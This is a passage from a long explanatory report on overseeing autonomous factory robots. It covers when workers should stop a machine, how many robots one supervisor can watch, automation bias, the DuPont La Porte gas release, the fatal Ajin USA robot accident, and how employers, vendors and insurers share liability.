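When a milling machine breaks, the employer bears the costs of both stopping and not stopping, so it can reasonably trade one against the other. When the robot hits someone, the employer keeps the savings from not stopping, but the injured person bears most of the harm. The formula would also give people on expensive production lines less protection. If a stoppage cost $80,000 instead of $8,000, the risk to a worker would have to be ten times as high before anyone stopped the machine.

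The preamble to the EU's 1989 framework directive states that workers' safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. In the United States, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. British law is more permissive, because employers need only do what is "reasonably practicable" and can therefore consider cost. But since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, they have been able to leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so they may have to take one even when it costs well more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

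Every plant in practice puts a price on injuries when it decides how wide to make an aisle or which scanner to buy, since none spends without limit on preventing them. Engineers can make those decisions carefully, and inspectors can review them. They are a poor reason to let a supervisor with a late delivery make the same calculation in his head while someone stands beside the robot.

When stopping a robot could itself hurt people, the decision should depend on whether stopping or continuing puts people at greater risk, not on the cost of a late delivery. Pilots face this choice when deciding whether to abandon a landing. A go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away, carries a higher risk of losing control than other phases of flight. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) concludes that pilots should go around only when continuing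 would be riskier. The same test suits a humanoid robot that might fall on someone if it stopped mid-stride.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor can act on a problem only if he has time. Researchers on human-robot interaction use two measures of time to estimate fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to put it right.

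Robots per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that the supervisor is dealing with while the others run. If each door-line robot runs for nine and a half minutes between problems, and each problem takes the supervisor 30 seconds, the ratio is 19 and he can handle 20 robots, which is the number he has.

But this works only if the problems arrive one at a time, evenly spaced. The supervisor would also be busy every second of his shift, with no time to notice anything the robots don't report. If the robots instead stop and call for help at random moments, and the time he needs varies around an average of 30 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about a minute and a half. Three or four of the twenty robots would be out of action at any moment. With ten robots, the average wait falls to about 20 seconds.

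The formula fails worst when many robots need help for the same reason. If the wireless link drops or a bad update reaches the whole fleet, all twenty robots may call at once. The last would wait nine and a half minutes, by which time the first would be due to call again. If no robot were to wait more than two minutes even then, one supervisor could look after only five. Robots that share software and a network are quite likely to fail together, so five is the better guide wherever a waiting robot could be dangerous. Where waiting only causes delay, a plant can reasonably choose a number between five and twenty.

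The trainee at the Wilpinjong mine found that even three bulldozers could be too many. At the autonomous haulage site where a controller looked after 25 trucks on average, each truck would have to run 24 times as long as a typical problem took to fix, according to the formula.

The door-line robot's neglect time ran out when it began to approach at odd angles, but it never called for help because its software detected no problem. A firm that measures neglect time by counting calls for help will miss such failures and overestimate how long its robots can safely go unwatched.

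### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A supervisor's screen is more interesting than a blank dial, but faults are much rarer than the double jumps were, and a shift is much longer than two hours.

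People also tend to accept what an automated system does even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. A Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. In the published study (Victor and colleagues, 2018), drivers had to supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for half an hour. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and their reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

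This is a problem for plants that rely on attention monitoring, such as cameras that check whether a supervisor is looking at the screen, because the drivers who crashed were looking at the road. They had presumably come to expect the car to deal with whatever was ahead, and had little time left when they realised it wouldn't.

The column also mentions students who followed a robot away from fire exits. Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran that experiment in 2016. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit, although the participants could have left by the door they came in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes before.

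The study had only 26 participants in a university building, so the exact figure means little. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged, or assumed that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. But a factory worker may well make the same assumption about a robot that her employer bought and a certification body checked. If she saw it back away from a rack and try again, she would naturally conclude that it was working as intended.

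### The landings that pilots don't abandon

Pilots are well trained, their own lives are at stake, and airlines give them a written rule about when to intervene. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is for instance too fast, too high or not ready to land, and the pilots are then supposed to abandon the landing and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. In 10,000 approaches, pilots would therefore continue with about 388 of the 400 unstable ones.

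The project surveyed pilots and managers around the world to find out why. Blajev and Curtis report that pilots had little awareness of the risks and didn't think the criteria were realistic. Managers were generally disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal. Because these findings come from web surveys, they are better evidence of how pilots and managers explain the behaviour than of what causes it.

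The rule itself is partly at fault. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's own guidance may have encouraged go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Flight crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Just over half of the landings in which an aircraft left the runway followed a fully stable approach. A pilot who has landed safely from many unstable approaches therefore has some reason to doubt the rule, though personal experience is a poor guide to accidents this rare.

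The project's estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents also looks too high. The project multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (about 65%) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided (83%). This works only if a go-around would prevent other kinds of landing accident just as often. But even a much smaller benefit would justify the effort to improve compliance.

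A factory can expect the same problem if its stop rule mostly catches harmless events. The door-line plant could tell workers to stop any robot that comes within 30 cm of a rack, but if robots pass that close forty times a shift without touching anything, workers will soon stop following the rule. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines rewrite the criteria so that crews find them relevant. They also suggest that automatic alerts on the flight deck could be the single most effective improvement, because the decision would depend less on the judgement of a pilot who is busy landing.

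### The familiar alarm at La Porte

Early on 15 November 2014, operators at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, responded to an alarm and made things worse. About 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped inside a manufacturing building and killed three operators and a shift supervisor.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) traces the release to solid material that had plugged the line feeding methyl mercaptan into the process. The plug cleared without anyone realising it, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas piping. At 2:51 am, according to the report as quoted by Perez, high-pressure alarms began to sound for equipment inside the building.

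Staff already had a familiar explanation for high pressure. Liquid had collected in the waste-gas piping for years because of a design flaw in a 2011 project, and staff believed it was mostly water. They had daily instructions to drain it into the building, with no extra breathing protection. When the pressure rose, workers went to drain the pipe as usual, but this time it held methyl mercaptan.

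The operators had an alarm, authority to act and a routine for doing so, and they acted. But they had no sign that this alarm was different from earlier ones. If the ordinary cause explains an alarm ninety-nine times in a hundred, assuming it again is reasonable but occasionally fatal. A display that showed flow through a supposedly blocked pipe next to the pressure reading might have helped them correct the guess, but a louder alarm about the pressure alone probably wouldn't have.

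The gas detectors could have warned the workers, but the company had set their alarms well above safe exposure limits. The alarms appeared on a control board, and staff there had to pass them on by voice because the building had no warning lights or horns for toxic gas. Workers had grown used to the gas's odor and investigated possible leaks by smell. Investigators also found no methyl mercaptan detectors on the third floor, where the leak began, according to The Texas Tribune (2015).

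### Production pressure and fear of reprisal

Neither of the building's rooftop fans was working that night, although someone had written an "urgent" work order nearly a month earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks working fans probably wouldn't have prevented a lethal atmosphere, because so much gas escaped. But when an urgent safety repair waits a month, workers learn something about how the plant ranks safety against output, whatever its written policy.

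Managers can discourage stops without threatening anyone. A stop appears in the shift's output figures, usually with a name attached, whereas a decision to carry on leaves no record unless something breaks, which is rare. In the milling example, an operator who followed the 2% rule could make 49 unnecessary stops before one that prevented an accident. In most workplaces, a manager would have questioned that operator's stops long before then.

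Some employers punish people openly, as the *Whirlpool* case showed. The two workers won in the Supreme Court, but only six years later, which is unlikely to reassure someone much when they are deciding whether to press a stop button.

Blajev and Curtis propose that airlines investigate every approach that continued to an unstable landing, without punishing the crew. Factory managers could similarly review every case in which a robot kept running after a warning and find out why nobody stopped it, instead of asking workers to justify each stop. Recording who let the robot continue, and why, would also balance the existing record of who stopped it.

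A plant can also make it less disruptive to raise a doubt. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Most pulls therefore disrupt production little or not at all, so workers can pull the cord for small problems. A "check this robot" button beside the red one would serve the same purpose on the door line, as long as someone answered it within a minute or so.

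### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez has tried to measure how often people or machines stop an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and coded the remaining 1,400. He then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

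In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers stopped it in 209 of the other 241, and a technical cut-off inside the system did so in 32. Stops were somewhat more common for systems that acted with little supervision (32%) than for ordinary tools (18%).

Perez also considered what could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where it wasn't stopped. In 340, somebody had a way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but didn't. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those, and technology in 126.

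For physical harm the proportions reverse, with the missing element being technical in 51 cases and legal in 13. A security robot at a Californian shopping centre, for example, ran into a small child in 2016 and resumed its patrol once the way was clear. Perez concludes that the technology to detect the hazard in time didn't exist. The shopping centre took its robots out of service within days, but he doesn't count that as a stop because the harm was already over.

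This fits the case for automatic stops at close range, but it is weak evidence about factories. Only 9 of the 51 technical gaps involved robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems that had, for instance, given harmful medical advice. The breakdown by type of harm was also exploratory, because Perez had not registered it among his hypotheses before he had his results.

The 80% figure can't be used to estimate how often people fail to stop AI systems in general, because the database lists only things that went wrong and were publicly reported. It will rarely include cases where a worker stops a robot before it touches anyone. It may also omit accidents inside a plant, unless they are serious enough to attract a journalist or an inspector.

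Perez also defines a possible stop broadly, counting a stop as possible even if the technology for it had not yet been invented. That helps explain why he classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. He therefore groups incidents where the robot lacked an ordinary scanner with incidents where it needed a detector nobody had yet built, though these are very different failures for an employer to answer for.

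Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding, each without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category, chance alone would have produced agreement about 63% of the time. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases. Perez gives no agreement figure for the distinction between legal and technical gaps, on which his main argument depends.

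The two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the coding in five. He resolved disagreements by rules he had set beforehand, and decided the ones involving physical harm himself. He reports that the main results hold if he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed. The large gaps, such as 51 against 13, would remain even if there were many coding errors, but smaller differences may not.

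### Whether training and clear signals help

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Perez cites, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green concludes that people can't perform the checks these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes flawed systems look acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and to win public approval. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

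Green's critique describes the door-line supervisor fairly well. He watches twenty machines that are nearly always right, through a display that doesn't show the rack, and the plant can point to him whenever someone asks who is in charge. That doesn't settle whether he should also take the blame. The critique fits the worker less well, because Green studied officials who use algorithms to make decisions about people, where a mistake may not come to light for years, if ever. The worker can see the rack tilt, and she will know within seconds whether pressing the button helped.

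Some evidence also suggests that preparation changes behaviour. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people on a simulated process plant, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, the aid gave some of them a wrong diagnosis. Those participants later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. However, the training didn't reliably stop them from following a wrong recommendation, which was the worst error.

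This is a small laboratory study, but together with the Volvo experiment it suggests that experiencing a failure prepares people better than being warned about it. Airlines have applied a similar principle for decades by training pilots in how automation can fail. The Straits Times notes that airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. The go-around figures show that this training isn't always enough, since a pilot who can fly the manoeuvre may still decide against it.

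Clear signals seem to help most when they tell people what to do. Boston's escalator campaign told riders to press the button, and in the next incident somebody soon did, though two incidents are weak evidence. At La Porte the pressure alarm was clear enough, but the workers' usual response to it was wrong. The Volvo drivers got a reminder to watch the road but no warning that the car was about to hit something.

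A plant can test whether its supervisors intervene by staging faults. During an ordinary shift, with the aisle closed to people, engineers could make a robot stop short of its station without warning the supervisor and time how long he takes to react. The tests should also show whether workers on the floor report the faults. If someone misses one, the engineers should treat that as a flaw in how oversight is set up rather than in the person.

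Such a test needs a fair number of trials. A supervisor who catches twenty staged faults out of twenty might still miss as many as one in seven over the long run. Poor performance takes fewer trials to detect. If supervisors miss five of the first ten faults, the plant should give each of them fewer robots or have the safety controller stop the robot in that situation. Another reminder to pay attention is unlikely to make much difference.

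## What the employer answers for

If the door-line robot crushes a worker's foot against the rack, investigators will start with the firm that runs the plant. Safety law holds that firm responsible for deciding that people and robots would share the aisle, even though it didn't build the robot or write last night's software.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

Employers in the United States, Europe and South Korea have much the same duties. They must assess the risks, keep people away from dangerous movement, control who enters a machine's working area, train staff and make sure contractors know the site's rules. Regulations differ more in how closely they prescribe the method.

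South Korea's unusually specific safety rules require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an industrial robot, or sensing devices such as pressure mats where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence. An employer doesn't need the fence if the labour ministry accepts that the robot meets Korean or international safety standards. British regulations from 1998 instead specify the result, which is that nobody should be able to reach a dangerous part while it is moving. The United States has no federal standard written for robots, so OSHA relies on its general rules for guarding and lockout and on employers' duty to remove recognised hazards.

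The EU's 1989 framework directive requires employers to adjust their precautions as circumstances change. An update that alters how a robot approaches a workstation is such a change. An employer that assesses the risks when it installs the robots and never reviews the assessment is probably in breach, even if nobody gets hurt.

Employers can easily overlook contractors because they know the machine better than the plant's own staff. In November 2023 a robotics firm's employee was checking a sensor at a vegetable-handling site in South Korea when a robot arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor, killing him. The robot had apparently misidentified him as a box of peppers. Police said they would investigate the site's safety managers. British employers owe a duty to contractors as well as to their own staff, and in the United States OSHA can cite several firms for one hazard, including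 the one that controls the site.

### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea was 20 and worked in Cusseta, Alabama, at Ajin USA, which makes car parts for Hyundai and Kia. A staffing agency had placed her there, according to the Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). Bloomberg's *Inside Alabama’s auto jobs boom* (2017) describes frequent faults, slow maintenance and a production quota that her team rarely met. She worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, hoping for a permanent job that would raise her pay from $8.75 to $10.50 an hour, according to Portside's copy of the article.

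On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped the line. The team called maintenance, but nobody came. The fullest account of what followed is in *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a February 2023 decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). OSHRC is the independent agency that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's penalties.

Ajin's written procedure for entering a robot cell required workers to switch the robots to manual and open the rear gate, which cut the robots off through an interlock. Each person then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that nobody could close it. That day a security camera recorded the assembly manager and several others walking in through the front gate without fitting any locks. A line supervisor followed them less than a minute later, and Elsea went in about half a minute after him. She was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor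 when a robot started up and its arm pinned her against another machine. Her co-workers freed her, but she died in hospital the next morning.

Bloomberg reported that Elsea took a tool and went in to clear the fault herself, but the video shows two of her supervisors inside before her. A new worker who sees her supervisors standing among the robots has good reason to think it is safe to join them.

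She would also have seen people enter cells without locking out all day. In the 15 minutes before the accident, operators did so five other times, with a supervisor present each time. One operator testified that changing a welding tip took three to four minutes with the lock and one to two without it. Another said she changed tips four or five times a day. These estimates suggest that skipping the lock saved each operator eight to ten minutes a day.

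Ajin's managers knew that employees were bypassing lockout. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources warned them about it by email and said that some managers condoned it. The safety manager complained in November 2015 that management had not addressed the problem, and wrote again six weeks before Elsea died. An OSHA inspector had walked through the plant that March and seen no lockout failures, but news of his visit had spread, and one operator recalled that everyone "scrambled" to find their protective equipment.

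### The lock that nobody used

Ajin's procedure let anyone who entered the cell prevent the robot from restarting by putting a lock on the open gate. This safeguard failed because each person could leave the locking to someone else. The line supervisor conceded at trial that one lock from any of them would have kept the robot still. He said he had assumed the cell was already locked out, but agreed that the rule required everyone to add a lock regardless.

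Nobody at Ajin effectively had the job of refusing entry. The procedure included a check that everyone going in had a lock on the gate, but the supervisors, who were the natural people to make that check, had gone in themselves. The safety manager saw the problem and wrote emails about it, but evidently couldn't make anyone act on them. In the terms used for the door line, he had the knowledge, but the authority belonged to managers who also had to get a stopped line running again.

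The robots at Ajin were ordinary industrial arms in gated cells and did not choose their own actions. The same gap would be more dangerous with an autonomous robot, because people inside the cell would find it harder to predict what it would do when it started.

### Who paid, and how much

Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful breach of the lockout standard, a misdemeanour (Insurance Journal, 2020). No individual pleaded guilty or was sentenced in the case. According to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the court fined the company $500,000, the statutory maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also put Ajin on probation for three years under a safety plan with weekly inspections, an outside auditor and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

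OSHA originally sought a separate $2,565,621 in civil penalties, nearly all of it from Ajin and just under $50,000 from the two staffing agencies combined. It didn't cite Hyundai or Kia, although OSHA's head, David Michaels, said their production targets were so high that suppliers' staff often worked six or seven days a week. The year before, he had warned managers at both carmakers about conditions at their suppliers.

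The judge left Ajin with about $1.33 million to pay. He dropped some charges because they relied on an unsigned interview note or a witness who never appeared. He also dropped the charge that Ajin had failed to provide locks. About 22 of the 30 or so workers OSHA interviewed said they had no locks, but company records showed that Ajin had issued them to some of those workers. He reduced five violations involving unguarded welding machines from wilful to serious, which cut the penalty for each from $124,709 to $12,471.

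Ajin argued that five of the lockout violations should count as one serious violation, because a single correction would fix them all. That would have reduced the penalty for the five from $623,545 to at most $12,471. The judge refused, reasoning that each person who enters without a lock commits a separate act, and that one person's compliance doesn't protect another.

In March 2023 the Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) announced the result as if it were settled. Later that month, OSHRC's *Briefing Notice* (2023) reopened the wilful findings, the judge's use of the guilty plea and potentially the size of the penalties. The Commission then spent about two years without enough members to decide cases, according to Mondaq. The case was still pending in OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close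 of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026). According to OSHRC's list, the Commission issued a decision in September 2026, its first since November 2024, but it concerned another company. Ten years after Elsea's death, only the penalties that Ajin stopped contesting are certain, including nearly $250,000 for her own entries without lockout.

One operator told OSHA that she had routinely entered cells without locking out while the supervisor was nearby. Ajin later dismissed her for entering one without a lock.

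### When managers face criminal charges

Ajin's managers might have been in more personal danger in another country.

| Country | What can lead to a criminal case after a death | Which individuals are exposed | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | A wilful breach of a specific safety standard that kills an employee | In practice, company officers at most | Six months in prison for a first offence; company fine of up to $500,000 |
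| Britain | Exposing people to a risk, unless the firm proves it did all that was reasonably practicable | Directors and managers who consented to the breach or whose neglect contributed to it | Two years in prison; unlimited fines |
| Germany | Negligently causing the death | Anyone whose negligence contributed to it | Five years in prison; a separate fine for the company |
| South Korea | A death that follows from failure to set up and run the required safety system | The chief executive, or whoever effectively runs the business | At least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won; company fine of up to 5 billion won |

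Britain also has an offence of corporate manslaughter, for gross failures in which senior management played a substantial part. Individuals can be charged with ordinary manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The American federal offence applies only when an employer has broken a specific standard, so a death caused by a robot hazard that no standard covers can't lead to a charge under it, however reckless the employer was. An appeals court also ruled in 1991, in *United States v. Doig*, that prosecutors can't use it against an ordinary supervisor for aiding the employer's offence. State prosecutors sometimes go further. After a worker died in an industrial oven at a Bumble Bee tuna plant in Los Angeles in 2012, they charged two managers as well as the company, which agreed to pay $6 million.

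South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in 2022 and since 2024 has covered businesses with as few as five employees. It targets the people who run the firm. The head of Korea Steel received a year in prison after a falling steel part killed a subcontractor's worker, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December 2023. Prosecutors applying this law to Ajin would have asked what its chief executive had done about the warnings since 2014. British prosecutors could have asked the same of each manager who had received them.

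Under the Korean approach, a chief executive who faces prison may put more effort into proving that a safety system exists than into making it work, and Ajin had a good procedure on paper. Still, the approach puts the risk on someone who, unlike a line supervisor, has the power to hire more maintenance staff or lower a quota.

### Why "the robot decided" is no defence

Most of these duties are about letting people get near a machine that could hurt them, not about choosing its movements. This weakens an argument the employer's lawyer might make, that the robot's learned controller, rather than anyone at the plant, chose the movement that injured the worker.

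The judge found against Ajin without deciding what had made the robot restart. Under the test he applied, OSHA had to show that a standard covered the situation, that the employer broke that standard, that workers were exposed to the danger and that the employer knew of the conditions, such as people in a cell with no locks on the gate. An employer needn't have known that those conditions were dangerous, let alone predicted the robot's exact movement.

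An employer weakens its argument by insisting that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do. The lockout standard is meant to protect people from "unexpected" start-up, which an earlier ruling defined as start-up without adequate advance notice. A robot that controls when it moves fits that definition very well. The employer's claim also makes it harder to explain why people were within the robot's reach.

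British law reaches the same result by putting the burden on the employer. In 2003 a dumper truck in Lancashire tipped over and buried its driver under the load, and nobody could establish exactly why. In *R v Chargot* in 2008, the House of Lords upheld the convictions of the firms and a director. Prosecutors had only to show that the work exposed the driver to a real risk, and the firms then had to prove that they had done everything reasonably practicable. A factory that can't explain its robot's behaviour is in a similar position.

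American employers can plead that a worker's misconduct was unpreventable if they had a rule, taught it, checked for breaches and enforced it. This defence doesn't carry over easily to robots, because the law doesn't oblige a robot to follow safety rules. The judge in Ajin's case also noted that where a standard requires a physical guard, employers can't rely on people's careful behaviour instead. Surely they can't rely on a robot's good behaviour either.

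The employer may have a defence when something defeats a precaution it reasonably relied on. Suppose an undisclosed change in the vendor's overnight update shrank the area that the door-line robot's safety scanner covers, and the plant's usual tests couldn't have revealed it. The 1989 directive allows EU countries to limit an employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, and an American employer could argue that reasonable diligence wouldn't have uncovered the danger. Both defences depend on what the employer did beforehand, so a plant that let the vendor install anything overnight, without notice or testing, would struggle to establish either.

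### Payment without proof of fault

Fines go to the government, and few injured workers receive restitution on the scale of the $1 million for Elsea's estate. In the United States their money normally comes from workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that each state runs under its own rules. The worker doesn't have to prove anyone was at fault. The insurer pays for medical treatment and typically about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit. In exchange, the worker generally can't sue the employer, even for obvious negligence.

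Workers' compensation is very valuable to a worker hurt by an autonomous robot because she can collect it without finding out why the learned controller turned left. But it pays nothing for pain, and death benefits go mainly to dependants, so the death of a young, unmarried worker may cost an insurer very little.

The exceptions vary by state, but most states allow a suit if the employer meant to injure the worker, which is hard to prove. Some treat tampering with a guard as a special case. Ohio law presumes intent if an employer deliberately removes a safety guard and someone is injured as a direct result. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), New Jersey's highest court let a worker sue over a rolling mill whose guard the company had kept tied back for years, except when OSHA inspectors visited. Alabama allows suits against individual co-workers, including supervisors, who wilfully remove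 a manufacturer's safety device. A manager who approves a scanner bypass on an autonomous robot could therefore risk personal savings as well as the company's money.

Agency workers have two possible employers and often can't sue either. The agency usually provides the compensation insurance, and many states also protect the host firm from lawsuits if it directs the worker's daily tasks. Elsea's family sued for wrongful death in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2016). Beasley Allen's *Work Injury* (2016), from the family's law firm, names the defendants as Ajin and Joynus, one of the two agencies. The Department of Labor says the other agency, Alliance, hired her. If so, Joynus couldn't easily have claimed an employer's protection, but Ajin might have. The outcome of the suit doesn't seem to have been reported.

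A worker who can't sue the employer will look for someone else with money to sue, and the obvious candidates are the robot's manufacturer, the integrator and the software supplier. This happens even when the employer was mostly to blame, so American lawsuits over robot injuries are a poor guide to who caused the injuries.

In Britain, injured workers can sue their employers, who must carry insurance for such claims, and can separately claim a state benefit without proving fault. If a third party's fault made the equipment defective, a 1969 law treats the injury as also due to the employer's negligence, so the worker can sue the employer and leave it to pursue the supplier. This law should apply if a flaw in the vendor's software makes the robot defective, but whether a learned controller's bad choice counts as a defect is still open to argument. German workers mostly can't sue their employers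 unless the harm was intentional. South Korean workers can collect state accident insurance and sue for the remainder.

### Where the cost ends up

When a worker wins a claim against a supplier, the compensation insurer can recover from the award what it paid the worker, and the supplier may then demand a contribution from the employer. States differ on whether the employer must contribute. In Illinois, the employer's contribution normally can't exceed the compensation it owed the worker.

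Suppose a door-line worker receives $300,000 in compensation and then wins $2 million from the robot's manufacturer. The court finds the employer 60% to blame and the manufacturer 40%. Leaving out legal costs, the payments under the Illinois limit would be as follows.

| Step | Worker | Employer and its insurers | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | +$300,000 | −$300,000 | 0 |
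| Award against the manufacturer | +$2,000,000 | 0 | −$2,000,000 |
| Insurer recovers its payment from the award | −$300,000 | +$300,000 | 0 |
| Manufacturer's claim against the employer, limited to $300,000 | 0 | −$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Result | +$2,000,000 | −$300,000 | −$1,700,000 |

The manufacturer is 40% at fault but pays 85% of the total, so it will try to avoid this in the sales contract. If the employer gives up the limit on its liability, it pays its 60% share, or $1.2 million. If it signs an indemnity, a promise to cover the manufacturer's losses, it could end up paying the whole $2 million, including the manufacturer's share. Some states restrict indemnities that cover the manufacturer's own fault. An employer can sign away most of its protection in a purchase order that its safety staff never see.

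Software vendors also commonly cap their liability to the customer at the previous twelve months' fees. For a robot that rents for $2,500 a month, the cap would be $30,000. If a bad update stopped the door line for a day and cost $400,000, the plant would bear $370,000 of it. The cap doesn't bind an injured worker, who never signed the contract. British law doesn't let a firm exclude its own liability for negligently causing death or injury, but two firms may still agree which of them ultimately pays.

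Insurance may not cover these promises. A compensation policy pays an injured employee whether or not AI caused the injury, but it typically excludes liability that the employer took on by contract. The employer would have to claim for that under its general liability policy. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could adopt from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI, defined as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a robot controller that responds to a camera image with a set of joint speeds fits that definition. If the insurer won, an employer that had indemnified its robot vendor would have to pay out of its own funds.

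No public collection of signed contracts or paid claims seems to show how plants and vendors divide these losses for autonomous robots. When the logistics company GXO agreed in 2024 to rent humanoids from Agility Robotics for several years, the announcement didn't mention who would pay for an injury. Chinese insurers began selling policies for humanoid robots in 2025, but they seem to have published little about claims. A plant manager who wants to know what other firms have agreed to will probably have to ask an insurance broker.

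## What manufacturers, integrators and software suppliers answer for

If the door-line robot crushes a worker's foot, she can usually collect compensation without proving anything about the robot. To recover from the firms that made, programmed or installed it, she normally has to bring a product claim and prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. European law doesn't require her to show that anyone was careless, but several firms will each have a reason to blame someone else's part of the system.

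### Changes that were each safe alone

Suppose the accident happened as follows. The integrator's route left 50 cm between the robot's side and the rack. The safety scanner kept stopping the robot when it drifted slightly towards the rack, so a maintenance worker shortened the scanner's side field from 40 cm to 10 cm, using a setting the integrator had left unlocked. Under the old software, the robot never strayed more than 10 cm from its route. Last night's version can swing it up to 45 cm towards the rack as it tries a new angle. This morning the worker stood at the rack with her foot 15 cm out from it, and the robot swung towards her at 0.5 m/s. The robot needed 20 cm to stop, but the shortened field left it only 10 cm.

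Any one of three changes would have prevented the injury to her foot. The old software would have kept the robot 25 cm away. The original scanner field would have stopped it before it began to swing, because her foot was already within 40 cm. If the integrator had left 80 cm beside the rack, even the widest swing would have ended 20 cm short.

The software supplier can therefore reply that the scanner was there to deal with whatever the learned controller did. The integrator can reply that 50 cm was ample for the robot it installed, and the employer that the shorter field had worked for weeks. These replies don't defeat the claim, since the law generally accepts that an injury can have more than one cause. But it is hard to show what would have happened without the update. An expert would have to run both versions of the software in the same situation many times, because a learned controller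 may move the robot differently if the camera image changes slightly. If the robot swung out dangerously in 3 of 100 replays with the new version and in none of 100 with the old, that would be good evidence against the update. But the supplier's lawyer would point out that a hundred clean replays can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3%.

Proving the defect is harder still. An expert can often find the wrong number or missing check in a conventional program, but a learned controller may contain no such specific error. The worker then has to argue from the robot's behaviour that a robot isn't safe enough if it swings 45 cm towards a rack where people stand.

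Damage is usually easy to prove. It becomes contentious if, for example, the robot pinned the injured person's foot for four minutes because nobody could move the robot without power. Doctors may then have to estimate how much of the injury came from the impact and how much from the delay, since a different firm might be at fault for the delay.

### The directive that applies from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that firms first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law still governs products from before 9 December. The original text had "after 9 December", so neither law would have covered a robot first sold on that day. The Union corrected the date in May 2026, but the European Parliament's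 *Liability for defective products* still has the original one.

The door-line plant bought its robots in spring 2027, so the new rules apply to them. It is less clear whether the new rules cover a robot sold in November 2026 that receives new software a year later. The new directive counts software as a product, so a lawyer could argue that the later version is itself a new product. The supplier would argue that it is part of the old robot, and courts will have to decide.

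A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the other products likely to be used with it and any ability to keep learning after sale. The software supplier therefore has a weaker case for relying on the scanner, because it can easily foresee that a plant will shorten a scanner field that keeps causing needless stops. The release of a safer version later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, although a court may take a recall into account.

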